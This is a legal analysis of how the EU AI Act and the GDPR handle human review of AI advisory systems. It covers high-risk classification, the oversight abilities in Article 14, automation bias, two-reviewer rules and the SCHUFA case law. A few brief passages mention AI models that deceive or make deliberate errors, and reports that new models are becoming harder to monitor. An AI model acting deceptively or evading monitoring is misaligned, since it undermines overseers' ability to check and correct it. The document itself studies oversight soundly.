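Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents an assistant as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose, and the system is high-risk. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the examples and marketing promote them. Business groups fear that the guidelines will classify too many systems as high-risk (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*).

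Their concern is understandable, because almost every popular assistant can evaluate a job application. But under the opposite rule, a provider could sell an assistant to every welfare agency in Europe and avoid the oversight requirements by not mentioning benefits.

Providers that clearly and consistently exclude high-risk uses can stay outside the high-risk rules. Responsibility may then move to the customer, because under Article 25 an organization that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. A welfare agency that bought an assistant to draft letters and then used it to score claims for fraud could become responsible for the system's design as well as its use.

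### Draft guidelines and postponed dates

The Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026, and closed the consultation on July 23. The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It had probably not done so by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered a new draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights that month but did not mention final classification guidelines.

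Even the Commission's final guidelines would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court could decide, for example, that a recommendation which officers routinely reject does not materially influence their decisions. Until it rules, national authorities will probably start from the Commission's interpretation.

The high-risk rules themselves do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, for Annex III systems and a year later for products. Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

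- **December 2, 2027**, for systems that are high-risk under Annex III
- **August 2, 2028**, for high-risk systems in regulated products

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that providers could use to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, only in October 2026.

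Systems already in use may have longer to comply. Under the draft guidelines, which predate the amendment, older high-risk systems generally come under the Act only after a significant change in design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without one. A welfare agency could therefore use an old fraud detector for several more years before the Act requires anyone to make it easier to oversee.

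### What the Act leaves out

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems, including advisory ones, that are marketed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, regardless of how much harm they could do or whether the organization involved is a ministry or a private contractor. The preamble justifies this on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force.

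The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. If a company sells the same data-analysis system to an army and a police force, it must make the system comply with the Act for the police, but the army's use remains excluded. A military buyer might benefit from logs or warnings built for civilian customers, but the Act would not require it to use them.

The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research and testing on AI before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A system that advises a laboratory on how to train its next model may fall under one of these exclusions. If it doesn't, because the laboratory also sells it as a commercial assistant, advising on model training is still not a use listed in Annex III.

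The Act's list of high-risk uses omits many other consequential subjects. It covers systems that rank employees for promotion and systems designed to influence how people vote in an election. It does not cover a system that advises a board to buy a competitor, and it generally does not cover systems that advise elected officials on how to govern. The list mostly concerns decisions about identifiable people and the safety of essential infrastructure. It covers few choices that affect everyone a little without singling anyone out.

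The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, but Article 7 allows this only within the eight existing areas. Adding a new area, such as fiscal policy or corporate strategy, would take new legislation. Before adding a use, the Commission must also consider whether a human can override the system's recommendations. A minister's unlimited right to refuse a plan could therefore count as a reason to leave the AI adviser off the list, even if the minister cannot tell when to refuse.

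Governments already take advice from AI on such subjects. In June 2025, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would join the country's cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. The system was to analyze decisions as they were being made and give technical advice.

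The Emirates are outside the EU, but a member state could appoint a similar adviser. If its provider described it only as a tool for economic and administrative policy, the cabinet would have no duties under Article 14. If the description covered any question a government might face, including who should receive asylum, the draft guidelines suggest that the whole system would be high-risk.

A government can also get advice from AI without announcing it or appointing the system to a role. In August 2025, Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used AI tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. An ordinary subscription is enough to start such use, so nobody had to classify it.

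### The three cases

The fraud detector in the benefits case is almost certainly high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A detector whose score leads an officer to stop a household's payments fits this description well.

Annex III explicitly exempts financial fraud detection in its entry on credit scoring but not in its entry on benefits, which suggests that the legislators deliberately left the exemption out of the benefits entry. This weakens the provider's best argument, which is that the system detects fraud and leaves eligibility to the officer.

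The exemption in Article 6(3) would not help the provider either. The system evaluates a specific claim, so the provider could not argue that its work is preparatory. It also profiles claimants by predicting their honesty from personal data. The system would still be high-risk if an officer decided every claim personally. From December 2027, or later if the system is old enough for the transitional rules to apply, the officer should have the support that Article 14 requires.

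In the targeting case, the system is outside the Act if its purpose is exclusively military, however many of its recommendations the commander can check. Because of how the EU and its member states divide their powers, the Act excludes such advice even though it may get a family killed, while covering the advice in the benefits case, which may lead to a family losing its income. Any limit on the commander's reliance on the system then has to come from the law of armed conflict, national rules or political commitments on human control.

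No exclusion applies to the budget case, but it fits none of the listed high-risk uses. The plan might cut a benefit for a million people without an evaluation of any individual's eligibility. It might decide the next election, but its purpose is to manage public finances, not to influence votes. A specialized forecasting system sold for this task would not be high-risk, and the minister would have no rights or duties under Article 14.

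The answer may be different if the minister consults a general-purpose assistant. Suppose its provider advertises it for every kind of office work, so that it counts as high-risk because someone could use it to select job applicants. On a literal reading of the Act, the ministry is then using a high-risk system even when it asks about tax. A court might well limit the duties to the listed uses, because the Act ties oversight to a system's risks and context. Either way, the provider would have tested its safeguards against unfair hiring and wrongly refused benefits, and those tests would be of very little help in judging whether a ten-year fiscal plan is sound.

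### Whether the rules for general-purpose models fill the gap

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which companies use to build assistants and other systems. It has applied since August 2025 and does not depend on whether a use is listed in Annex III. Its rules are therefore the same for a model that advises a finance minister as for one that advises a welfare office.

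Providers of these models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The voluntary code of practice for these providers lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks to assess.

In the budget case, a provider that tests for deception before release may find deliberate errors that no finance ministry could. But a model that passes every test for manipulation can still make ordinary mistakes, such as overestimating economic growth in the 2030s.

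The people whom this chapter makes responsible also work inside the company that makes the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four functions that the code requires providers to assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. All four concern managing the model's risks, and none involves reviewing a particular recommendation before it takes effect. The chapter does not require the minister's office to appoint a reviewer either.

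Outsiders also have limited means of checking the providers' work. Uuk describes an open letter from November 2026 in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. Meanwhile, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

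A finance ministry with a specialized forecasting system may not benefit from this chapter, because a model that only predicts tax revenue is not general-purpose. Two other parts of the Act still apply. The ban on harmful manipulation and deception covers AI systems of every risk class, but an honest forecast that turns out wrong does not violate it. The ministry must also take measures to support the development of its staff's knowledge of AI. The Act originally required organizations to ensure a sufficient level of this knowledge, but the European Union reduced the requirement in 2026. A course on how forecasting models fail would probably satisfy the current duty, and might help the staff ask better questions about the ten-year plan.

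## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks of the reviewer

Article 14 sets out what people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do. It does not explicitly require that they be able to tell good advice from bad. Critics have worried more about systems that act without waiting for a person. For example, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's oversight rules are poorly suited to autonomous agents. But several of the abilities that Article 14 lists are also of little use to a reviewer who cannot check an advisory system's advice, even though such systems look easier to oversee because their outputs take effect only when a person acts on them.

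### "Effectively overseen"

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them throughout the period they are in use. A provider therefore cannot comply just by testing the system before sale, but the paragraph does not explicitly require anyone to verify each recommendation.

Under paragraph 2, the aim of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A competent provider will already have fixed the obvious errors, so those that remain are often the ones a reviewer is least likely to notice.

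Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system and intervene in order to reduce its risks "substantially". They concede that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, says in a non-binding guide to Article 14 that, all else equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the verification and governance must be. On that view, a reviewer's inability to check the advice is a reason for stronger measures elsewhere. A provider could argue, against this, that a system which only advises has little autonomy and needs only light measures.

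The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. A fraud detector could link each score to the bank transactions behind it, and its instructions could limit how many files an officer handles in a day. Either measure might let the officer check some advice they otherwise couldn't, because checking depends on the reviewer's time and tools.

### The five abilities

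Paragraph 4 lists five things that providers must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". This qualification lets a provider adapt the list to the system, but it is less clear that a provider may drop an ability because no reviewer could have it. The words "when technically feasible" appear only in paragraph 3, where they limit the measures that a provider must build into the system. This suggests that a provider may omit a built-in measure because it is technically infeasible, but may not leave the system without effective oversight for that reason.

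Item (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. It remains largely useful when the officer cannot check the advice, although it does not expose errors that follow no visible pattern. An officer who cannot judge any single fraud flag can still notice that the tool flagged nobody on Monday and half of all claimants on Tuesday. If the officer knows that the tool is often wrong about self-employed people, they can disregard it on those claims.

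Item (b) addresses automation bias and expressly mentions systems that provide recommendations for human decisions, but it requires only that reviewers can "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why it names only this one. The European Parliament had earlier gone further, calling for safe design and training to overcome the bias. It warned, citing experiments, that people may trust AI more than their own judgment.

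A reviewer who is aware of automation bias knows that some of their agreement with the system is probably unjustified, but not in which cases. Suppose an officer reacts to a warning about this bias by refusing a tenth of the recommendations from a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time. If the officer can't check the advice, the refusals are in effect random, and accuracy falls from 95 to 86 percent.

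Laux and Ruschemeier call this kind of mistake overcorrection and fear that item (b) encourages it. A provider can show that it takes the bias seriously by having the system warn that its outputs may be wrong, while the deployer and the people affected bear the consequences of unnecessary refusals. Legislators may have accepted this. Laux and Ruschemeier offer one interpretation in which the Act tolerates human error as long as the power to decide does not shift to the machine.

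AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, which is more demanding than a warning. In a test environment, the system is set to produce some wrong outputs, and the deployer records whether staff notice them. In AESIA's example, a system that advises on social aid proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official must notice and correct the error. Such a test can reveal that a reviewer is not paying attention. But an official who catches an absurd amount may still miss a plausible wrong one, so good results on crude errors are weak evidence of how well staff can oversee advice they cannot check.

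Item (c) requires that reviewers be able to interpret the output correctly, which is different from judging whether it is true. An officer may correctly read a fraud score of 0.8 as meaning that about 80 of 100 similar claims were fraudulent, and still not know whether this claim is fraudulent.

Interpretation can sometimes expose a mistake. AESIA suggests counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the system to give a different result. Such an explanation might show that the score would have been low if the claimant had not moved house twice. An officer who knows that both moves were to a women's shelter then has a reason, independent of the system, to reject the score. An explanation that lists forty small statistical factors will probably not help the officer.

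Item (d) gives the reviewer the power to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A reviewer who cannot check the advice has no good way to choose when to use this power. The power to reverse is more valuable than the others, because advice that could not be checked before a decision may be easy to check afterwards. For example, an officer who had no time to investigate a claim before stopping the payments may receive the claimant's payslips a week later.

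Item (e) requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". This is useful for a machine that acts by itself, but halting an advisory system mostly means going back to deciding without it, which is safe only if the organisation still has people who can do the work. The Parliament had also raised this problem, noting that people who work with AI may miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills.

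### Whether a second reviewer helps

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule if they consider it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the most likely uses.

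The table shows the effect of adding a second reviewer. It assumes 1,000 matches, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers who make mistakes independently. The deployer acts on a match only if every reviewer confirms it.

| | Wrong matches acted on | Correct matches acted on | Share of actions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who is right 70% of the time | 15 | 665 | 2.2% |
| Two such reviewers | about 5 | about 466 | 1.0% |
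| One reviewer who refuses 10% at random | 45 | 855 | 5% |
| Two such reviewers | about 41 | about 770 | 5% |

If both reviewers have some ability to recognize a false match, the second more than halves the share of actions that are wrong, though the deployer also loses about 200 correct matches. If neither can check, the second reviewer only reduces the number of actions, so fewer innocent people are stopped but each action is just as likely to be a mistake as before.

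Real pairs will often do worse than those in the table, because a second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already confirmed a match may simply agree, which adds no evidence. The requirement to verify "separately" guards against this. Recital 73, the passage of the Act's preamble on oversight, is otherwise fairly lenient. One of the two people can be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record the verifications.

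The rule makes sense for faces because people can compare two photographs themselves. Two officers looking at the same unexplained fraud score would not gain much from each other. A second officer would help if they had different information, for instance from visiting the claimant.

### Instructions, staff and explanations

Article 13 supplies some of what the reviewer needs. It requires providers to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. The accuracy and performance figures matter most when the reviewer cannot check the advice itself and can judge only its source. However, these figures come from the provider's own tests, and a tool may perform differently on a particular city's claimants.

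The provider may also lack the information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank to study the problems of building recruitment tools around other companies' general-purpose models (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). If the model's developer discloses too little, the tool's provider struggles to show compliance with the Act, and the deployer in turn struggles to oversee the tool. A welfare agency would have the same problem if its fraud detector relied on an outside language model.

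Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If "necessary competence" includes the ability to judge the advice, the deployer may have nobody to appoint. If it means the ability to operate the system properly, an ordinary officer could qualify after a short course.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that item (b) requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises at the deployer's workplace, where fatigue, workload and task complexity contribute to it. They think Article 26(2) can plausibly be read together with Article 14 to require deployers to address the causes they control as well. On this reading, an agency that gave its officers three minutes per file could be in breach even if the provider had designed the warnings well.

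Deployers must also suspend a system when risks or malfunctions arise, which VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, lists among their oversight tasks. They can do this without knowing which individual recommendations are wrong, because an audit showing that a fifth of them are wrong would be reason enough.

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of most Annex III systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

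An officer who could not check a fraud score may be able to explain little more than that they followed it. The explanation can still be valuable, because the claimant often has information that the officer and the system lack. For example, a claimant who learns that the tool counted a loan from her sister as undeclared wages can produce the loan agreement. But Article 86 applies only after the decision, and it does not itself oblige the agency to change anything.

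### Three ways to read Article 14

These provisions leave open whether a provider may supply a high-risk system whose advice nobody can check. On a strict reading, the provider may not market such a system for a high-risk use. On a formal reading, it may if reviewers know about automation bias and have the power to refuse the advice. On a system-level reading, it may if someone monitors how well the system performs over many cases.

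The strict reading gives the word "effectively" its full meaning. Recital 73 supports this reading because it says oversight mechanisms should, as appropriate, help people make informed decisions about whether, when and how to intervene. A reviewer can't make an informed decision to reject a particular recommendation without some way to judge it.

But paragraph 4 never mentions the correctness of an output. Paragraph 5 explicitly requires verification of individual outputs, but only for biometric identification. The Act also lists banned practices separately, in Article 5, so it would be odd for the legislators to leave a ban on all uncheckable high-risk advice to implication.

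The strict reading can also work against the aim of reducing risk. The reviewer in the earlier example, who is right in 70 percent of cases, can improve on a system that is wrong in 40 percent of cases but should defer to one that is wrong in 5 percent. A rule that allowed only systems whose mistakes a reviewer can usefully correct would ban the more accurate system and permit the less accurate one.

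The formal reading stays close to the wording of paragraph 4, which refers to being "aware" and being able "to decide". It is also easy to apply, because an inspector can confirm that a warning and a refusal button exist. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat item (b) as a simple duty to notify.

They reject the formal reading. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they think this requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures worked. They argue that it should oblige providers to take measures that actually make automation bias less likely. Article 26(2) also counts against the formal reading, because it requires overseers to be competent, and a person hardly needs special competence to know that they may say no. A power to refuse advice that the overseer cannot check also does little to serve the aim of Article 14(2).

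The system-level reading fits item (a) well, because one observes "operation" and "unexpected performance" over time. Under Recital 73, people should also be able to address a system's impacts over its lifecycle. In Baum and Laux's account, an overseer need not take part in every decision, but might read daily logs or carry out weekly audits and then have someone adjust or retrain the system. They also suggest dividing oversight into layers, so that a structurally independent person who reviews overall patterns can compensate for a frontline officer who is too close to the system. However, they aim to classify the causal roles people play, and say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms.

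For high-risk systems, however, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action. It is wary of review after the fact because damage to someone's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. Item (d) also refers to "any particular situation", so a deployer could not replace the power to refuse with a quarterly report, which might improve later decisions but would not compensate people the system had already wronged.

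The text and aim of Article 14 best support a system-level reading that keeps the reviewer's power to refuse individual outputs. Monitoring can reduce the risks of advice that the reviewer cannot check, which the right to refuse mostly cannot do alone. Even on this reading, effective oversight is probably impossible when nobody can check the advice in individual cases or measure its quality over many, and the system should not be on the market for that use. A tool that assesses whether asylum seekers are telling the truth could be one example, because if the authority rejects them and they leave the country, it may never learn which of them were honest.

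### What the EU's Court of Justice has been asked

No EU court appears to have chosen between these readings yet. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two sets of questions to the EU's Court of Justice as the first cases to invoke the Act's substantive provisions directly. Both come from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria and concern Article 86. Smith wrote in May 2026 that neither could yet succeed under that article, and that timing was not the only problem.

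One case began when a telecoms company brought a claim against a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argues that the company's automatic fee calculation falls under Article 86, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025). *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists 17 questions, including whether a court may demand the source code and whether a judge can review the automated decision. These questions concern computer-generated invoices, so the answers may have little bearing on a person who receives advice.

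EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes the other case, in which an expert in a dispute between two insurers used software to prepare a report for the court. The expert adapted the software to European standards and verified its calculations against professional knowledge. The Bulgarian court asks whether the expert must manually verify the result, and whether such verification satisfies the right to an explanation and the principle of human oversight.

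A Court of Justice ruling that every output needs manual verification would give some support to the strict reading, but the Court may never decide that question. EU Law Radar notes that the relevant entry in Annex III covers systems that assist judicial authorities, and that a court-appointed expert is not a judicial authority. The expert could also check the calculations, so the Court does not need to decide what should happen when nobody can check them.

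### Testing compliance and writing the standard

To enforce Article 14, a regulator has to find out whether oversight works. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that this is difficult because Article 14 requires a capability, but outsiders can observe only procedure, such as whether the deployer appointed someone and trained them.

Proving automation bias in a particular case is harder still. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one decision is rarely enough, because psychologists usually establish a bias from many decisions in an experiment. Recreating the reviewer's work as an experiment would probably cost too much for a lawsuit, so they expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the system's records and people's working conditions. Time stamps might show, for example, that an officer approved hundreds of files within seconds of opening them.

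Even an expert may not know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which breaks the provider's promise, but an employer might still consider the result fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios. If people disagree about whether the output was wrong, they will also disagree about whether the reviewer should have rejected it.

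*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test oversight. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether reviewers have been told about automation bias, whether they have had training, and whether there is a stop button. This costs little, but a deployer could pass with oversight that does not work. Researchers could instead observe reviewers using the system and measure how many bad outputs they detect and correct. Such studies are expensive, their results may not apply to other workplaces, and they may need repeating when the system or the staff changes.

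Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with the study, for example by requiring a study when the checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. The choice of test matters a great deal when reviewers cannot check the advice, because using a checklist in effect means adopting the formal reading, while a study could show that the reviewers' refusals are no better than chance.

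A good study has to measure unnecessary rejections as well as missed errors, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. It also needs enough errors. At a 5 percent error rate, 200 ordinary cases contain only about ten, so researchers would probably have to plant more, and the planted errors would have to resemble real ones.

European standards may settle some of this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among ten areas in which the Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

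The standard on oversight is still a draft. In December 2025, AESIA referred to a draft that combined oversight with logging and transparency. On August 7, 2026, DIN, the German standards body, published a separate document on oversight in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public could comment through DIN until October 7. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is a draft from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It offers guidance and is not specific to EU law.

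The European draft has a clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, so under the draft a warning is evidently not the only possible measure. It groups oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, and it also covers cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. This structure leaves room for a system-level reading. For biometric identification, the draft includes mechanisms to keep manual reviewers independent of each other. A two-person rule needs this independence for the second opinion to add anything.

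The draft mainly addresses organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it applies less directly to a deployer's staffing and deadlines. But it does specify how providers should describe the oversight measures that deployers must carry out.

### The welfare officer under each reading

In the benefits case, an officer can check the fraud flags with an hour per claim, but can do little more than read the score in three minutes.

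On the strict reading, the provider could still sell the tool, but its instructions would have to set conditions. For example, an officer might need to have the bank statements and enough time to contact the claimant before stopping any payments. The agency would break the law if it ignored those conditions, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. This is a sensible way to protect claimants, though the agency would lose much of the time it hoped to save.

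On the formal reading of Article 14, the officer who reviews a flag in three minutes provides enough oversight if he or she has heard about automation bias and can reject the flag. Michigan's experience with MIDAS, described earlier, shows how little human review may achieve.

On the system-level reading, the agency would have to measure the tool's performance. It could choose 200 flagged claims at random every few months and have investigators examine each one thoroughly without seeing the score or any explanation of it. If the tool is wrong 5 percent of the time, they should find about ten mistakes. If the errors are concentrated among self-employed claimants, as in the earlier example, about eight of the ten will involve that group. The agency could then tell all its officers to disregard the tool on claims from self-employed people.

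Monitoring can therefore give the officer the missing independent grounds for refusal. However, it may never reveal rare errors, and it provides those grounds only after some households have lost their income. The power to reverse a decision and the right to an explanation matter more to those households than the audit does, because their own documents may settle the question once someone at the agency reads them.

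## Human review under the GDPR and UK data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions, does not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, because the decision is then not solely automated. An organization that uses an advisory system therefore has a reason to argue that its reviewer was meaningfully involved, and someone harmed by the advice has a reason to dispute this.

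### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't object.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court interprets the word broadly. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect. One example in the GDPR's preamble of a decision the article covers is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

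The three exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and laws that authorize the practice. Paragraph 3 guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the decision only in the first two cases, but the Court has held that an authorizing law must provide the same rights.

Paragraph 4 is stricter about sensitive data, such as health data. Automated decisions may rely on it only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This matters to welfare agencies because disability benefit claims contain a lot of health data.

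### Token and meaningful involvement

Regulators took the view early that a decision can be "solely" automated under Article 22 even if an employee formally approves it. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, wrote in its guidelines on automated decisions that an organization cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies computer-generated profiles without actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

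These guidelines are not binding, and "competence" is as ambiguous here as in the AI Act.

The ambiguity has serious consequences because Article 22 has no middle category. If a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, the article does not apply, although the GDPR's general rules on fairness and accuracy still do. Otherwise, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The European Parliament's rejected wording, "solely or predominantly", would have covered cases where a person contributes something to the decision but the machine contributes most of it. Under the enacted wording, a court has to decide whether Article 22 applies to those cases.

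### The SCHUFA judgment

Companies used to assume that Article 22 did not apply to a loan refusal when an employee made the final decision, even if that employee relied heavily on a computed score. The Court of Justice overturned this assumption on December 7, 2023, in its first ruling on the article, as Noguera explains in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*.

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how likely consumers are to pay. It scores people by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, referred to as OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong.

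SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, calling these trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

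If SCHUFA had succeeded in arguing that it made no decision, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. The lender had made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA produced the score.

The Court avoided this result by locating the decision at an earlier point in the process. It reasoned as follows:

1. The concept of a decision is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
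2. SCHUFA's calculation is profiling by automated means, so it meets the condition of being solely automated.
3. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The score therefore affects the person significantly, whoever signs the refusal.

The score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The Court also describes such a score as playing "a determining role". The bank employee's involvement does not change this because it comes after the decision has been made in law.

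The Court supported this interpretation by pointing to the purpose of Article 22. If a score were treated as only preparatory, businesses could circumvent the article by dividing the work between two companies, and the person affected would lose the right to learn about the logic behind the score.

In this judgment, the Court did not set out what a reviewer must be able to check, although it had done so to some extent in an earlier judgment on air passenger data. It accepted the description in the Wiesbaden court's question of banks relying heavily on the scores, and did not examine what a loan officer does with a score. It did not decide whether the bank's refusal was also a solely automated decision, and it left the Wiesbaden court to assess whether German law authorized the scoring.

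It is also unclear how to measure whether someone draws strongly on a score. If a tool flags 1,000 claims as fraudulent and 950 of the flags are correct, an officer who investigates every claim perfectly confirms 950, and one who approves everything unread confirms all 1,000. Both follow the tool in almost all cases, but only the second depends on it. A court could learn more from a test in which officers decide some of the claims without seeing the score. The careful officer would still identify the fraudulent claims, while the other would have no basis for deciding.

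### Whether SCHUFA covers an organization's own system

The Court ruled on a credit agency that passes a score to another company, and it warned about circumvention in cases with "three stakeholders". When a welfare agency runs its own fraud detector and decides on the claims, there are only two stakeholders, the agency and the claimant.

On the day of the judgment, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) that the ruling also applies to many AI systems that only make suggestions, such as software that pre-sorts job applications or picks suitable patients for a medical study. Such a suggestion resembles a SCHUFA score if it plays a decisive role and rests on criteria that people can barely comprehend. To keep the decision human, the person who makes it needs the expertise and time to scrutinize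 the suggestion in each case.

The commissioner objects that banks have to trust SCHUFA's assessment blindly because they cannot check it. This objection is very close to a rule against uncheckable advice.

Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, consider such readings overstated. They read the judgment as covering only outputs that carry heavy weight in the final decision, so a score that is one factor among several would not qualify. They doubt the judgment's factual premise because credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to rely on the score alone. They also suggest that courts could distinguish cases in which nobody loses access to information, since that loss was a large part of the Court's concern.

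The argument about information is the best reason not to apply SCHUFA to an organization's own system. A welfare agency that runs its own detector can explain the score and the decision, so a court could examine whether its officers' involvement was meaningful. The contracts are less persuasive, since a clause requiring loan officers to consider other factors is weak evidence that they do.

But the broad reading is more convincing on this point, because most of the Court's reasoning does not depend on how many organizations take part. If the agency follows the score just as closely, the claimant suffers the same harm whether the agency buys the score from a contractor or computes it itself. It would be strange if the agency could avoid Article 22 by bringing the calculation in-house.

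The Hamburg commissioner's requirement that reviewers be able to scrutinize the output is harder to find in the judgment. The Court considered how much a score influences the outcome, not whether anyone could check it. An officer who can't check a score might ignore it, and the score would then have no influence on the outcome.

### National courts on advisory and nominally reviewed systems

Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a system that a public body used for its own decisions. The AMS, Austria's public employment service, had developed an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into high, medium and low groups. A jobseeker's group was meant to inform the support they received. Counselors could change the classification and had the final say.

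The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in 2020. A lower court lifted the ban, largely because counselors made the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside on December 21, 2023. It held that the computation could itself be an automated decision if the computed chances decisively shaped how counselors treated jobseekers, and that the lower court had to examine whether they did. The Supreme Administrative Court thus applied SCHUFA to a case where no third party supplied the score, though its ruling does not bind courts outside Austria.

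Courts in Amsterdam have dealt with the related problem of human review that is mostly nominal. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud. The company said specialist staff had examined the cases, and in 2021 the district court accepted that this was enough human involvement.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained the staff's qualifications or shown that they spoke to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. Speaking to the drivers would have been useful even if the staff could not evaluate the software's signals, because a driver might have had an innocent explanation for an unusual pattern of trips.

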